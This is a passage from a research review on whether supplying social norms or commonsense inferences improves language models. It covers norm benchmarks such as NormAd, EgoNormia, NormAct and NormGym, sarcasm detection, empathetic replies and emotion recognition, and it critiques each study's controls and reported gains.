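1. *Description only.* The model reads the scene and has to name the object. Guessing among the mugs would be right one time in three.
2. *Formal logic added.* The prompt repeats the scene as code in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Every object gets a label, so the clean mug becomes obj2 and the dirty ones obj3 and obj5. The code makes clear which mug is which, but it holds no information about what people expect.
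3. *Norms added.* The prompt also lists the test's norms, including that people should cook with clean tools and that in a cleaning task they should clean dirty items. The model has to see that the rule about clean tools applies because Jordan is cooking, count a mug as a tool, and pick obj2.

| Model | Description only | Logic added | Logic and norms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
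| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5% | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 44.2% | 44.1% | 70.5% |

The code made no difference on average, while the norms added 26 points. Two small models did no better with both the code and the norms than with the description alone, probably because the code confused them. No condition included the norms without the code, so the table can't show how those two models would have done with the norms alone.

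People didn't agree much on these scenes either, so the low scores in the first column may not come only from ignorance of everyday norms. Participants gave 460 responses to the 51 scenes that the researchers kept. They chose only the expected object in half of the responses, chose it along with other objects in about a third, and left it out in the rest. People could tick several objects, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. Still, a list of norms may work partly by showing a model which of several reasonable readings the researchers had in mind.

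### From a country name to an exact rule

An experimenter can also give the model a weaker hint than the norm itself. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) varied how specific the hint was, using the same etiquette stories as the cultural retrieval tests. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, where neutral means that the story neither follows nor breaks the norm.

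At the least specific level, the prompt adds only the country, Egypt. At the middle level, it also includes a value, respect and appreciation for the host's effort. This hardly helps, because Michael is trying to show appreciation. At the most specific level, it includes the rule that a guest should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance and appreciation, which makes it clear that Michael got it wrong.

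| Added to the story | Best models of 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Exact rule | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (Mistral 7B) | 95.6% |

GPT-4's score is probably too high, since versions of GPT-4 wrote the stories and checked that each one fitted its rule. The human score for country and value comes from only 36 stories, which students from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. It shows that locals can work out the rule from a vague hint. The 2024 models mostly couldn't, though their scores with the exact rule show that they could apply it.

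Newer models predict norms more accurately, at least typical ones. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with individual participants at judging everyday behaviour in the same scenarios, and found that the models made smaller errors. But *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found this problem when testing GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that underestimates how much norms differ between countries will tend to give the same verdict everywhere, so stating the norm is likely to help most in cases like Michael's, where the local rule differs from what people expect elsewhere.

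### Does a stated norm give away the answer?

A model seems to need little social understanding when it is given a rule to leave some food and a story in which the plate was empty. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the exact rule turns the task into an entailment problem, a check of whether one statement follows from another. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reading the Room*, a study of how models pick up unstated norms, that stating a norm reduces the task to following instructions.

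SNIC is especially open to this objection. The program that generated its scenes used the same norms that the prompt lists, so GPT-4.1's 99.6% shows that the model can apply the rules behind the answer key, but not that it would have thought of them or that people would apply them so strictly.

The objection weakens any claim that a model with a high oracle score understands people. It matters less for finding out where a model goes wrong. GPT-4.1 gained 40 points from the list, so its errors came from lacking the norms or not applying them unprompted. Llama 3 3B failed even with the list, so a better collection of norms would not have helped it.

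How much a stated norm reveals the answer also depends on the design. SNIC lists all its norms, so the model still has to choose the right one. NormAd supplies a single rule, but some of its stories are neutral cases that the rule doesn't settle. In one, the rule says that it is fine to compliment food whatever one thinks of it, but the story is about Alex sharing lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Even with the rule, the best models got only 42% of neutral stories right, compared with 98% for people. The researchers suggest that models are overconfident and too inclined to agree. The neutral label may partly explain this result, because sharing lunch is acceptable by most people's standards, and a model that answers "yes" may be relying on its own knowledge of manners, not misreading the rule.

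### Norms in first-person video

The writer of a story has already picked out the details that matter. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by using first-person video. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the best choice is to get to dry ground first. For each clip, the model picks the most appropriate of five actions, picks the best justification for it, and marks every action that would be sensible.

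The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. Language models drafted the options, the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and two people checked each remaining question. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always picking the same option would score about 25%.

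The researchers then read the reasoning that models had written on 100 of the tasks. Over 70% of the errors were about norms, either misjudging which actions were sensible or ranking competing norms wrongly. Fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene. Ranking errors made up a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors than of the weaker GPT-4o's, and a still larger share of people's errors. These shares are approximate because a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of why it chose an answer.

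If models see the scene but misjudge it, supplying relevant norms should help. Rezaei and colleagues tested a version of this by giving GPT-4o five examples from EgoNormia whose situations resembled the new one:

| GPT-4o's input | Right action and justification |
|---|---|
| Question and video | 39.8% |
| With randomly chosen examples | 41.3% |
| With the five closest examples | 49.2% |

Few studies of supplied social knowledge include a random control like this one. Here, 7.9 of the 9.4 points came from the relevance of the examples rather than from simply having examples. But worked examples also teach a model what kind of answer EgoNormia's question writers preferred. In a separate test with only 11 questions, on videos of robots helping people, the closest examples raised GPT-4o from one right answer to five.

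*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had people review EgoNormia's official answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer concerned cleaning up afterwards and ignored the immediate danger. NoRA has no fixed options, so people write down the visible facts, the reasons those facts support and the actions those reasons support, and a model has to do the same. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.82 for the facts but only 0.61 for the best action. Models often named a plausible action but gave the wrong facts and reasons for it.

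### Noticing which norm applies

Stating a norm gives a model both the rule and the information that a rule matters in the situation. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In its 550 computer-generated scenes, a model controls a character with an ordinary goal, such as reaching the other side of a road. The model can reach the goal politely, by using the crosswalk, or rudely, by walking straight across. The instructions don't mention the norm.

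GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts but followed the relevant social norm in only 24.7%. When the task involved used dishes, the models never washed them unprompted. Naming a broad category of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Naming the category alone therefore produced about half the gain of stating the exact rule.

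The researchers tried more kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro:

| Added to the prompt | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad category | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small model trained to spot relevant norms | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant details, with no norm | 67.1% | 50.2% |
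| Exact rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant details worked almost as well as stating the norm, so Gemini 3 Pro must already have learned most of these norms. Norms retrieved from NormBank barely helped, but nobody checked whether the retrieved entries were relevant, so poor retrieval may be the reason.

This can be reconciled with EgoNormia, where most errors lay in judging the norm rather than in seeing the scene. Both results are consistent with a model that knows the norm and sees the objects but fails to connect them. For example, a model can recognise a closed door, a bed and a stranger's bag without noticing that together they make the room private. EgoNormia would probably count that as an error of judgement. In NormAct, the person who wrote the description corrected this failure by choosing which details to mention.

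### Norms that nobody states

People who join a new workplace or group of friends learn its norms by watching what others do and noticing when someone disapproves, since they rarely get a list of rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn this way, and also tested them when they were given the norm.

A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other characters. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm also applies, such as one that closes an exit, sets the shape of the queue or makes everyone pause between moves. Any character who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training.

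The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and writes down what it believes the norm is. It then plays new rounds with that belief fixed, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. The main measure, joint success, counts rounds in which the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
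| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Stating the norm more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success. The 47-point gap is a cleaner measure of what a stated norm can add than results from SNIC or NormAct, where the norm may only remind a model of something it knows. Here, the model could not already have known the norms. The gap should be smaller for familiar norms. It was widest for norms about queues, which GPT-5.6 Sol followed in 20.8% of rounds after learning them and 91.7% after reading them. The human figure overstates typical performance because it counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm.

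The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from characters outside its group. It kept that belief while other characters broke the supposed rule 173 times without punishment, and changed its mind only after it was penalized itself. Most of the people who took the test, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

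Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, gave models group chats whose members follow an unstated habit, such as answering bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and had them write the next message. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 followed the habit in 47.4% of the 38 conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a local norm, without saying what it was, the rates rose to 81.6% and 84.2%. Both models could usually infer the habit from the conversation once they were alerted that one might exist.

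The same hint did little for GPT-5.5 and had mixed effects on other models. It fixed 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24 failures and broke none of its 14 successes. It fixed 7 of Claude Opus 4.8's 25 failures and broke 3 of its 13 successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded every response, so its own score should be treated with some caution.

Models can also mistake other people's habits for norms. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer joins a group discussing exam questions, and the others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Some members also had habits that nobody enforced. The models that were best at following the norm also copied the most habits. One model wrote itself a rule that combined the required symbol with another member's symbol and the made-up word "velmish".

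When the newcomer had a limit of 200 words and the habits used up many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering, success fell sharply because the models kept copying the habits. Children copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. Results were better when NormGym added an irrelevant behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of eight norms, but it had already mastered these norms. Stating the norm avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to separate it from the surrounding habits.

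### Conflicts, exceptions and norms that resist stating

SNIC's conflicts are easy to resolve because the experimenters settled them in advance. One listed norm is that someone tidying should deal with hazards before dirty items, so a model given the list is also given the ranking. Social Chemistry 101 does not rank its conflicting rules.

In NormAct, too, the causes of failure changed once the norm was clear. According to a classifier, the model failed by overlooking the norm in 47.3% of attempts with no help and 12.5% with the exact rule. Failures in which it sacrificed the norm for the goal, or the goal for the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9% of attempts. Even with the rule, the three models followed the norm and achieved the goal in only half of their attempts.

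A true norm can mislead a model if its exceptions are left out. SNIC has one norm that people should clean dirty items and another that they should not clean items someone is using. A prompt that stated only the first would direct a helper to clean the plate of a guest who is still eating. NormBank records conditions of this kind, but an experimenter who supplies a single rule has to foresee which exception will matter.

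*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on five norms. GPT-4o judged 98.75% of the written cases and 92.5% of the pictures correctly. The models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about how to treat people based on how they handled a violation, such as whether to punish someone who let it pass.

Some norms may be impossible to supply as a statement. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which nobody can express precisely as a single rule, even though people in the same culture largely agree on which acts break them. An experimenter can't create an oracle condition for an implicit norm, because any sentence they write will be wrong in some cases. Examples might convey such a norm better, and the gain from EgoNormia's closest examples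 is slight evidence that they do.

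## Sarcasm, emotion and intent in posts and conversations

Sarcasm usually relies on an unstated expectation that writer and reader share. When someone writes "I loved the movie so much that I left during the interval", writer and reader both know that people stay to the end of films they enjoy, so the reader concludes that the writer hated it. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) similarly describes sarcasm as a gap between literal meaning and intention that readers notice by considering how people would normally judge the situation.

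This made sarcasm detection look like a good use for COMET, the language model trained on ATOMIC's triples to write likely motives and reactions. For the film remark, COMET can write what the person wanted beforehand and what they wanted once the film had started, and the two clash. A classifier given both statements should detect the sarcasm more easily than one given only the word "loved".

### COMET and a sarcasm classifier

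Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2021), in *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?*, tested this idea. Their baseline was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, with a simple network on top that labels a text as sarcastic or not. The version with added knowledge works in five steps:

1. COMET writes what the person in the text probably wants (xWant) and what happens to them as a result (xEffect).
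2. COMET's answers are fragments such as "to save money", so a program adds the subject of the original sentence and BERT fills in a linking word, giving "they wanted to save money".
3. DistilBERT turns the text and the two statements into lists of numbers.
4. A graph network treats these as three nodes, links the text to each statement, and passes information along the links.
5. A small network reads all three nodes and chooses the label.

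The researchers used tweets from a competition on irony, Reddit comments, and headlines from the satirical site The Onion mixed with real ones from HuffPost. About half the texts in each set were sarcastic. The scores are averages over five random splits into training and test data:

| Model | Tweets | Reddit | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT alone | 69.09% | 67.95% | 96.13% |
| With COMET, information flowing both ways | 67.88% | 67.50% | 96.16% |
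| With COMET, from text to statements only | 68.66% | 67.35% | 96.14% |
| With COMET, from statements to text only | 68.40% | 67.54% | 96.18% |

COMET didn't help on any of the three datasets. On tweets, the best version with COMET scored 0.43 points below the best version without it. That is about four of the 958 test tweets, too small a gap to show that COMET hurt. The headlines left little room for improvement, and a model can probably reach 96% on them by learning how the two outlets write.

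To test whether the model used the COMET statements, the researchers hid parts of its input and measured how much its confidence in a label changed. Hiding the text changed it by 27.99% on average, and hiding the COMET statements changed it by 1.38%. In another test, they removed the text's node just before the final step. The model still scored about 67% if information from the text had already passed into the COMET nodes, but only 55.00%, not far above guessing, if it hadn't. This means the COMET statements alone contained very little information about whether the text was sarcastic.

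The two models gave the same label to 91.6% of the tweets. There are only two labels, so exactly one model was right on each of the remaining 80 or so tweets. Given the small net loss, COMET fixed roughly 34 to 38 answers and broke 42 to 46. Changes on this scale can happen by chance, and two training runs of the same graph counter on CommonsenseQA differed about as much.

### Where the inferences fit

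Four of the study's examples show what the classifier received:

| Post | Sarcastic? | COMET's inferences | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "final at 7am, I'm ready" | yes | wants to go to bed; has to go to work | yes, someone who wants to go to bed isn't ready |
| "Going to watch a movie about murder. merry christmas;)" | yes | wants to have fun; gets tired | no |
| A woman says she skips makeup because she is satisfied with her face | yes | wanted to look pretty; got compliments | no |
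| Someone wonders whether a book exists in audio | no | wants to be entertained; learns something new | no |

The joke in the Christmas post is the clash between murder and the season. COMET's relations cover what a person wants and what happens to them, but not what suits an occasion. For the makeup post, COMET's inferences seem to ignore the negation and describe a woman who does put makeup on. The inferences about the audio book are reasonable but irrelevant.

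COMET also writes a want and an effect for every post, sarcastic or not, so the classifier always receives something that might look like a contrast. This may explain why most of the errors that COMET introduced were on sincere texts. Of the Reddit comments that the baseline got right and the COMET version got wrong, 96.8% were not sarcastic. The share was 83.8% for headlines and 64.6% for tweets. The researchers conclude that the statements distract the classifier when a text is sincere. A simpler possibility is that the COMET version labeled more texts sarcastic overall, which would make it misclassify sincere texts and correct errors on sarcastic ones in similar numbers. The researchers don't report which texts it corrected, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

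They also conclude that common sense helps only with sarcasm that reverses a positive or negative judgement, like the film remark. Their evidence is that the share of sincere tweets among the broken ones fell to 57.1% when they kept only this kind of sarcasm. But that share doesn't show how many answers broke, and they give no accuracy for this subset.

### A later system that reports large gains

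Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Emotional Incongruity of Sarcasm by Commonsense Reasoning*, report much better results with their system, ECIR. It searches the web for the people and things that a post mentions, filters the results, and has GPT-4o write background knowledge from them. It then combines the post and this knowledge into a graph of linked words and uses a version of RoBERTa to look for contradictions between paths through the graph.

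The knowledge also differs in kind from COMET's. In one example, a sarcastic statement by Hillary Clinton, the system found that political opponents rarely praise each other in public. Another example depends on knowing that Donald Trump and Joe Biden are hostile to each other. COMET can't supply facts about particular people because it replaces names with PersonX.

| Test set | RoBERTa, no added knowledge | ECIR, knowledge written by a 3-billion-parameter model | ECIR, knowledge written by GPT-4o |
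|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh (tweets) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Reddit (politics) | 66.7% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| IAC-V2 (online arguments) | 76.6% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| iSarcasm (tweets) | 78.6% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| SemEval 2018 (tweets) | 70.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |

The gap between RoBERTa and ECIR can't all come from knowledge, because ECIR also adds the graph, the contradiction check and an extra training objective. On Ghosh, SensoryT5, which adds knowledge about the senses rather than about people, scored 86.1%, almost the same as ECIR. The iSarcasm scores look better than they are because only 18% of its posts are sarcastic, so a model that never answered "sarcastic" would be right about 82% of the time.

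Qiu and colleagues did test a version without the knowledge. They describe its performance as terrible but show the scores only in a chart. Removing the knowledge also impairs two other parts of the system. The contradiction check can then examine only the post, and the extra training objective, which slightly alters the knowledge, no longer works. They did not run a control with random knowledge, which would have kept both parts working.

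Using a 3-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o to write the knowledge lowered performance by only 1.0 to 1.9 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the web search supplies what a small model lacks. A small drop would also be expected if the content of the knowledge mattered little.

A model can also appear to improve when it only applies one label more often. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Generated Knowledge Prompting, in which the model first writes background statements, on posts with images. On one test set, Yi-VL, a model with 6 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 52.7 with this method and 45.8 with chain-of-thought prompting, but its accuracy was lower, at 55.7% against 59.2%. The model found more of the sarcastic posts because it labelled more posts sarcastic.

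Large language models now have the best sarcasm scores, according to *RAM-SD* (2026), but they are still sensitive to prompt wording and struggle with cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, lists commonsense knowledge among the techniques that make them more reliable. Without controls for the content of that knowledge, it is unclear how much it helps.

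### Empathetic replies

COMET seems better suited to conversations in which people describe what happened to them and how they feel. *CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021) used it to write replies for EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 conversations in which one crowd worker describes an experience and another responds. Each conversation is labelled with one of 32 emotions, which the system also has to predict.

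CEM gives the speaker's last message to COMET and gets five inferences for each of five relations. It leaves out xAttr, which describes a person's character, because judging people isn't part of empathy. It predicts the speaker's emotion from the conversation and the inferred feelings (xReact), and uses the inferred motives, needs, wants and effects only to write the reply. When a speaker said they had decided they were ready for a puppy, COMET suggested "excited" and "to get a dog", and CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" One of the older systems replied that it was glad the speaker did not get a dog.

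| System | COMET relations used | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task Transformer | none | 33.57% |
| CEM without feelings | the other four | 33.76% |
| CEM without the other four | feelings only | 36.42% |
| CEM | all five | 39.11% |

The full system gained 5.5 points over the best system without COMET, but almost none of that gain remained without the feelings (xReact). This makes sense because COMET's xReact outputs are mostly emotion words, such as "nostalgic, happy, sad" for a parent looking at old photos, and the labels are emotion words too. COMET's output is in effect a first prediction of the label. The other four relations don't feed into the prediction, so removing them can lower accuracy only by chance or indirectly, through the training that all parts of the system share.

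The ablations remove both the knowledge and the layers that process it, so they can't separate their effects. Sabour and colleagues didn't run a control with random knowledge. COMET may also have helped mainly by bringing in a pretrained language model. The version they used is built on BART, which had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, while the rest of CEM started from word vectors.

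Crowd workers compared CEM's replies with those of three older systems, using 100 pairs per system. They judged CEM's reply more empathetic in 50–54% of judgements and less empathetic in 33–42%. But CEM also had a training objective that discouraged stock phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that". The workers didn't compare CEM with a version that had this objective but no COMET, so either COMET or the objective could explain their preference.

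### Whose motive is it?

*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) extends CEM's code and raises emotion accuracy to 46.09%. Some of the gain may come from extra input, because the new system also runs COMET on each conversation's short situation description. Removing the component that gives less weight to irrelevant inferences raised accuracy slightly, to 46.89%. These are single runs, and Qi warns that such a small difference may be noise.

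One of the study's examples shows why filtering matters. A speaker complains that friends never pay for anything and always look to the speaker when the bill comes. From the conversation, COMET inferred the intentions "to avoid paying bills" and "to avoid responsibility", and the reactions "annoyed, angry, happy, sad, satisfied". The intentions are the friends', because COMET took the people who don't pay as PersonX. A system that treats PersonX as the speaker would conclude that the speaker is avoiding the bill. From the description of the situation, in which the speaker is sick of being used, COMET inferred the much better reactions "angry, sad, upset, frustrated, annoyed".

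*Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2024) also reports conflicts between the conversation and COMET's inferences from the last message. It addresses them by finding the part of the conversation that caused the emotion, such as "I just broke up with my girlfriend", and running COMET on that. *TOOL-ED* (2024) lets a large language model call COMET as a tool while writing a reply. These approaches give the system some control over COMET's input or when to use it, but COMET can still get wrong who did what.

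### Goals and situations in disaster tweets

Attribution theory, from psychology, describes how people explain behaviour, which they can attribute to the person, such as their character or wishes, or to the situation. Later versions, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises, also distinguish causing a bad outcome from being responsible for it, and being responsible from deserving blame.

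*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) uses the distinction between goal and situation to decide what knowledge a model needs. The model should consider the writer's goal when judging whether a disaster tweet seeks or offers help, and the situation when judging the tweet's theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering. The model supplies this knowledge itself, so the method is a form of knowledge introspection. It writes a sentence about the user's goal or a summary of the tweet, reasons step by step with that as a hint, and then picks a label.

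One tweet posted during a wildfire reads "Anyone with #Horses that need #shelter from the #lilacfire", followed by a link. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3 classified it as a request for help. When the model first wrote out the user's goal, its output described connecting horse owners with a place that could shelter the animals, and it correctly chose "help-offering".

The table shows F1 scores, averaged equally over the labels, for chain-of-thought prompting and for the new method:

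| Task and event | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking or offering help, Lilac wildfire | 80.8 → 88.7 | 77.6 → 81.8 |
| Seeking or offering help, Thomas wildfire | 82.5 → 86.2 | 79.4 → 87.4 |
| Theme, Alberta flood | 74.0 → 79.3 | 81.0 → 82.8 |
| Theme, Colorado flood | 79.4 → 83.2 | 83.6 → 84.8 |
| Theme, Chile earthquake (Spanish) | 67.3 → 72.3 | 77.9 → 79.6 |
| Theme, Italy earthquake (Italian) | 77.4 → 81.2 | 77.9 → 79.9 |

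All of these improved, and they improved more when the question was about help. The test sets are small, with 391 tweets for the Lilac fire and 333 for the Thomas fire, but the gains are consistent. Results in other languages were less consistent. On requests for help in Haitian Creole, the score of Google's Gemma 7B rose from 51.7 to 65.4, but on themes in Spanish and Italian it did worse than when the researchers just asked it to answer again without bias.

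However, a stated goal can be very close to the answer. "To connect people with a resource" is almost a paraphrase of "help-offering", so the first step may already do the classification, as some of Self-Talk's clarifications did for SocialIQA. The method also changes the instruction from "think step by step" to "think step by step about the user's goal", and that change alone might help. Salemi and colleagues didn't test the new instruction without the hint or with an irrelevant hint.

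With hints written by another model, Llama 3 dropped from 88.7 to 84.5 on the Lilac fire, while Gemma rose from 83.8 to 86.0. The other differences were about a point or less. The quality of the hints therefore had some effect on the help question. People who checked 180 hints for each task judged 98% of them faithful to the tweet and 85–95% helpful.

The researchers interpret the gains as evidence that models are biased in how they explain behaviour. The results don't establish this, since a hint can also help a model that has no such bias but overlooked the goal.

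### Recognising emotion

In emotion recognition, the conversation itself often supplies the information that a sentence leaves out. Jeong and Nyamathi (2026), in *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, measured this on IEMOCAP, a set of acted two-person conversations. With a fixed RoBERTa-based encoder, a small classifier scored about 65 (weighted F1) on four emotions when it saw a single turn and 79 when it also saw the previous ten. Sadness gained the most, 22 points, probably because sad turns can be as plain as "I guess". Anger, which people often state openly, gained only about 8.

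They then added ratings from SenticNet, which scores words and phrases on dimensions such as pleasantness. Averaged over ten training runs, the score fell by about 0.94 points on four emotions and barely changed on six. They suggest that the encoder already captured the information in the ratings, but note that they tried only the simplest way of adding them and that a more elaborate method might do better.

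Studies with large language models from 2025 report gains from added knowledge. *MEKiT* (2025) adds emotional and causal knowledge while training a model to find emotions in a text and their causes. Removing the emotional knowledge lowered F1 by 1.56%, removing the causal knowledge by 2.34%, and removing both by 3.87%. The researchers suggest that causal knowledge matters more because it covers situations missing from the training data, while much of the emotional knowledge repeats what is already there. In *Do LLMs Feel?* (2025), the largest gain came from adding interpretations of the speaker's explicit and implicit emotions to the prompt. As with the goals in the disaster tweets, such an interpretation may already contain the answer.

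Unrelated text can also lower a model's scores. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put 20 unrelated question-and-answer pairs, with an instruction to ignore them, before questions from a test of emotional understanding. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku fell substantially, and they fell again with 20 unrelated conversations instead. A study that uses random knowledge as a control therefore also needs a condition with no added knowledge.

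*Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (2026) compares different kinds of context in tests on recorded speech. Accuracy was 79.08% with the real preceding conversation, 75.87% with the same conversation in shuffled order, about 70% with unrelated context from the same speakers, and 68.38% with no context. Nearly all of the gain came from the content of the conversation. CEM could be tested the same way, by giving it COMET's inferences about someone else's conversation.

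## Interpreting people in images and videos

The writer of a post or story usually says what people did, but the viewer of a video has to work it out from movements, faces and voices. Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIAL GENOME*, give the example of a man raising his arm. A viewer who recognises a high five is using knowledge from outside the video, which shows only the movement. A model may therefore lack the knowledge to work out what people in a video are doing, or why.

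### From a still image to motives

*VisualCOMET* (2020) applied COMET's method to still images. One picture shows a man in the water, holding on to a statue. The model is meant to write what probably happened before (his ship began to sink), what he wants now (to save himself) and what may happen next (the water washes him away). A caption such as "a man in a black shirt swimming in water" would be accurate but leave all of this out.

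The researchers collected examples for 59,356 images from film scenes. They paid crowd workers to annotate each image in two stages:

1. One worker picked a person in the image and wrote what that person was doing, where, and with what likely intentions. Writing the description and the intentions together discouraged empty descriptions such as "standing" or "looking".
2. Two workers per description watched short, speeded-up clips from just before and just after the image. Each then wrote two to four likely earlier events and two to four likely later ones. The clips discouraged true but useless entries, such as that the person must have been born.

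This produced 1.47 million inferences, a fifth of them about intentions. The researchers then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on them, using the same kind of loss as COMET. The model's input was a list of numbers for the whole image, another list for each person in it, the written description, the place, and a marker for "before", "intent" or "after". To let the model tell people apart, the researchers added the numbers for each person in the image to the numbers for that person's tag in the text.

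To test the model, they had three people look at each of 200 images and judge whether the generated inferences were likely. The raters saw only the image. The table gives the percentage that the majority accepted:

| What the model received | Before | Intentions | After | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 42.9 | 36.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| Written description and place | 54.9 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 50.1 |
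| Image, description and place | 63.4 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| (Inferences written by people) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 81.4 |

A description written by a person helped more than the image did. Adding the description and place to the image raised the average by 22.8 points, while adding the image to the text raised it by 10.9. The image still corrected some errors, such as the text-only model's prediction that a woman sitting in an audience would "get off of the stage".

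The description may have helped so much because its writer had already decided what mattered in the scene. Gemini 3 Pro also improved in NormAct when a person described the relevant details for it. When VisualCOMET replaced the worker's description with one a model had generated from the image, the best average was 36.0%, slightly below the 38.2% for the image alone. So in 2020, much of the difficulty was in recognising what was going on.

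The inferences people wrote about later events scored lower than their other inferences. One likely reason is that the writers had seen the next few seconds of the film and the raters hadn't, so an event that did happen could look unlikely to the raters.

### COMET's inferences as input for video questions

Social-IQ tests models with questions about videos of people interacting. According to the survey *Towards Social AI* (2024), the questions cover the causes and intentions behind a situation, how and why people act as they do, and their mental states, traits and attitudes. In *External Commonsense Knowledge as a Modality for Social Intelligence Question-Answering* (2023), Natu, Sural and Sarkar added commonsense inferences to a model that answers these questions. COMET generated inferences from the text accompanying each video, and VisualCOMET generated them from the images.

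A system can either join the added inferences to the model's existing input or supply them as a separate kind of input, alongside pictures, sound and words, and have the model combine them all later. Natu and colleagues report higher accuracy than the best earlier systems on the two-option version of the test.

It is hard to read this as better reasoning about people, because a model can do well on Social-IQ without the video. *Perceptual Score* (2021) measured how much models relied on each kind of input when judging whether an answer was right, and found a score of 15.24 for the answer text and 3.25 for the video. In the same paper, a classifier trained on the answers alone scored 68.65%, while a reproduction of the original Social-IQ model, which received all the inputs, scored 64.84%.

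The researchers traced the problem to a sentiment bias, which meant that an answer's tone was a clue to whether it was correct. As with CEM, COMET's words for feelings could help a model match an answer's tone without adding useful information about the people in the video.

*Multi-Modal Correlated Network with Emotional Reasoning Knowledge for Social Intelligence Question-Answering* (Xie and Park, 2023) uses knowledge about emotions differently, on the newer Social-IQ 2.0, where each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. For each question, Xie and Park used a language model trained to recognise emotions to compare the right answer with the wrong ones, and selected the two wrong answers whose emotions were least like the right one's. During training, an extra objective pulled the main model's representation of the video towards the right answer and away from those two. This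 objective has the same form as the one that trained RACo's search, with answers in place of passages.

| Input to the model | Accuracy on Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Text only (transcript summary, question and answers) | 73.55% |
| Text and video | 74.35% |
| Text and sound | 74.01% |
| Text, video and sound | 74.91% |
| All three, with the emotion objective | 75.94% |

Adding both video and sound to the text raised the model's score by only 1.4 points. The model could get most of its score without seeing a face or hearing a voice, although the text included a summary of what people in the video said.

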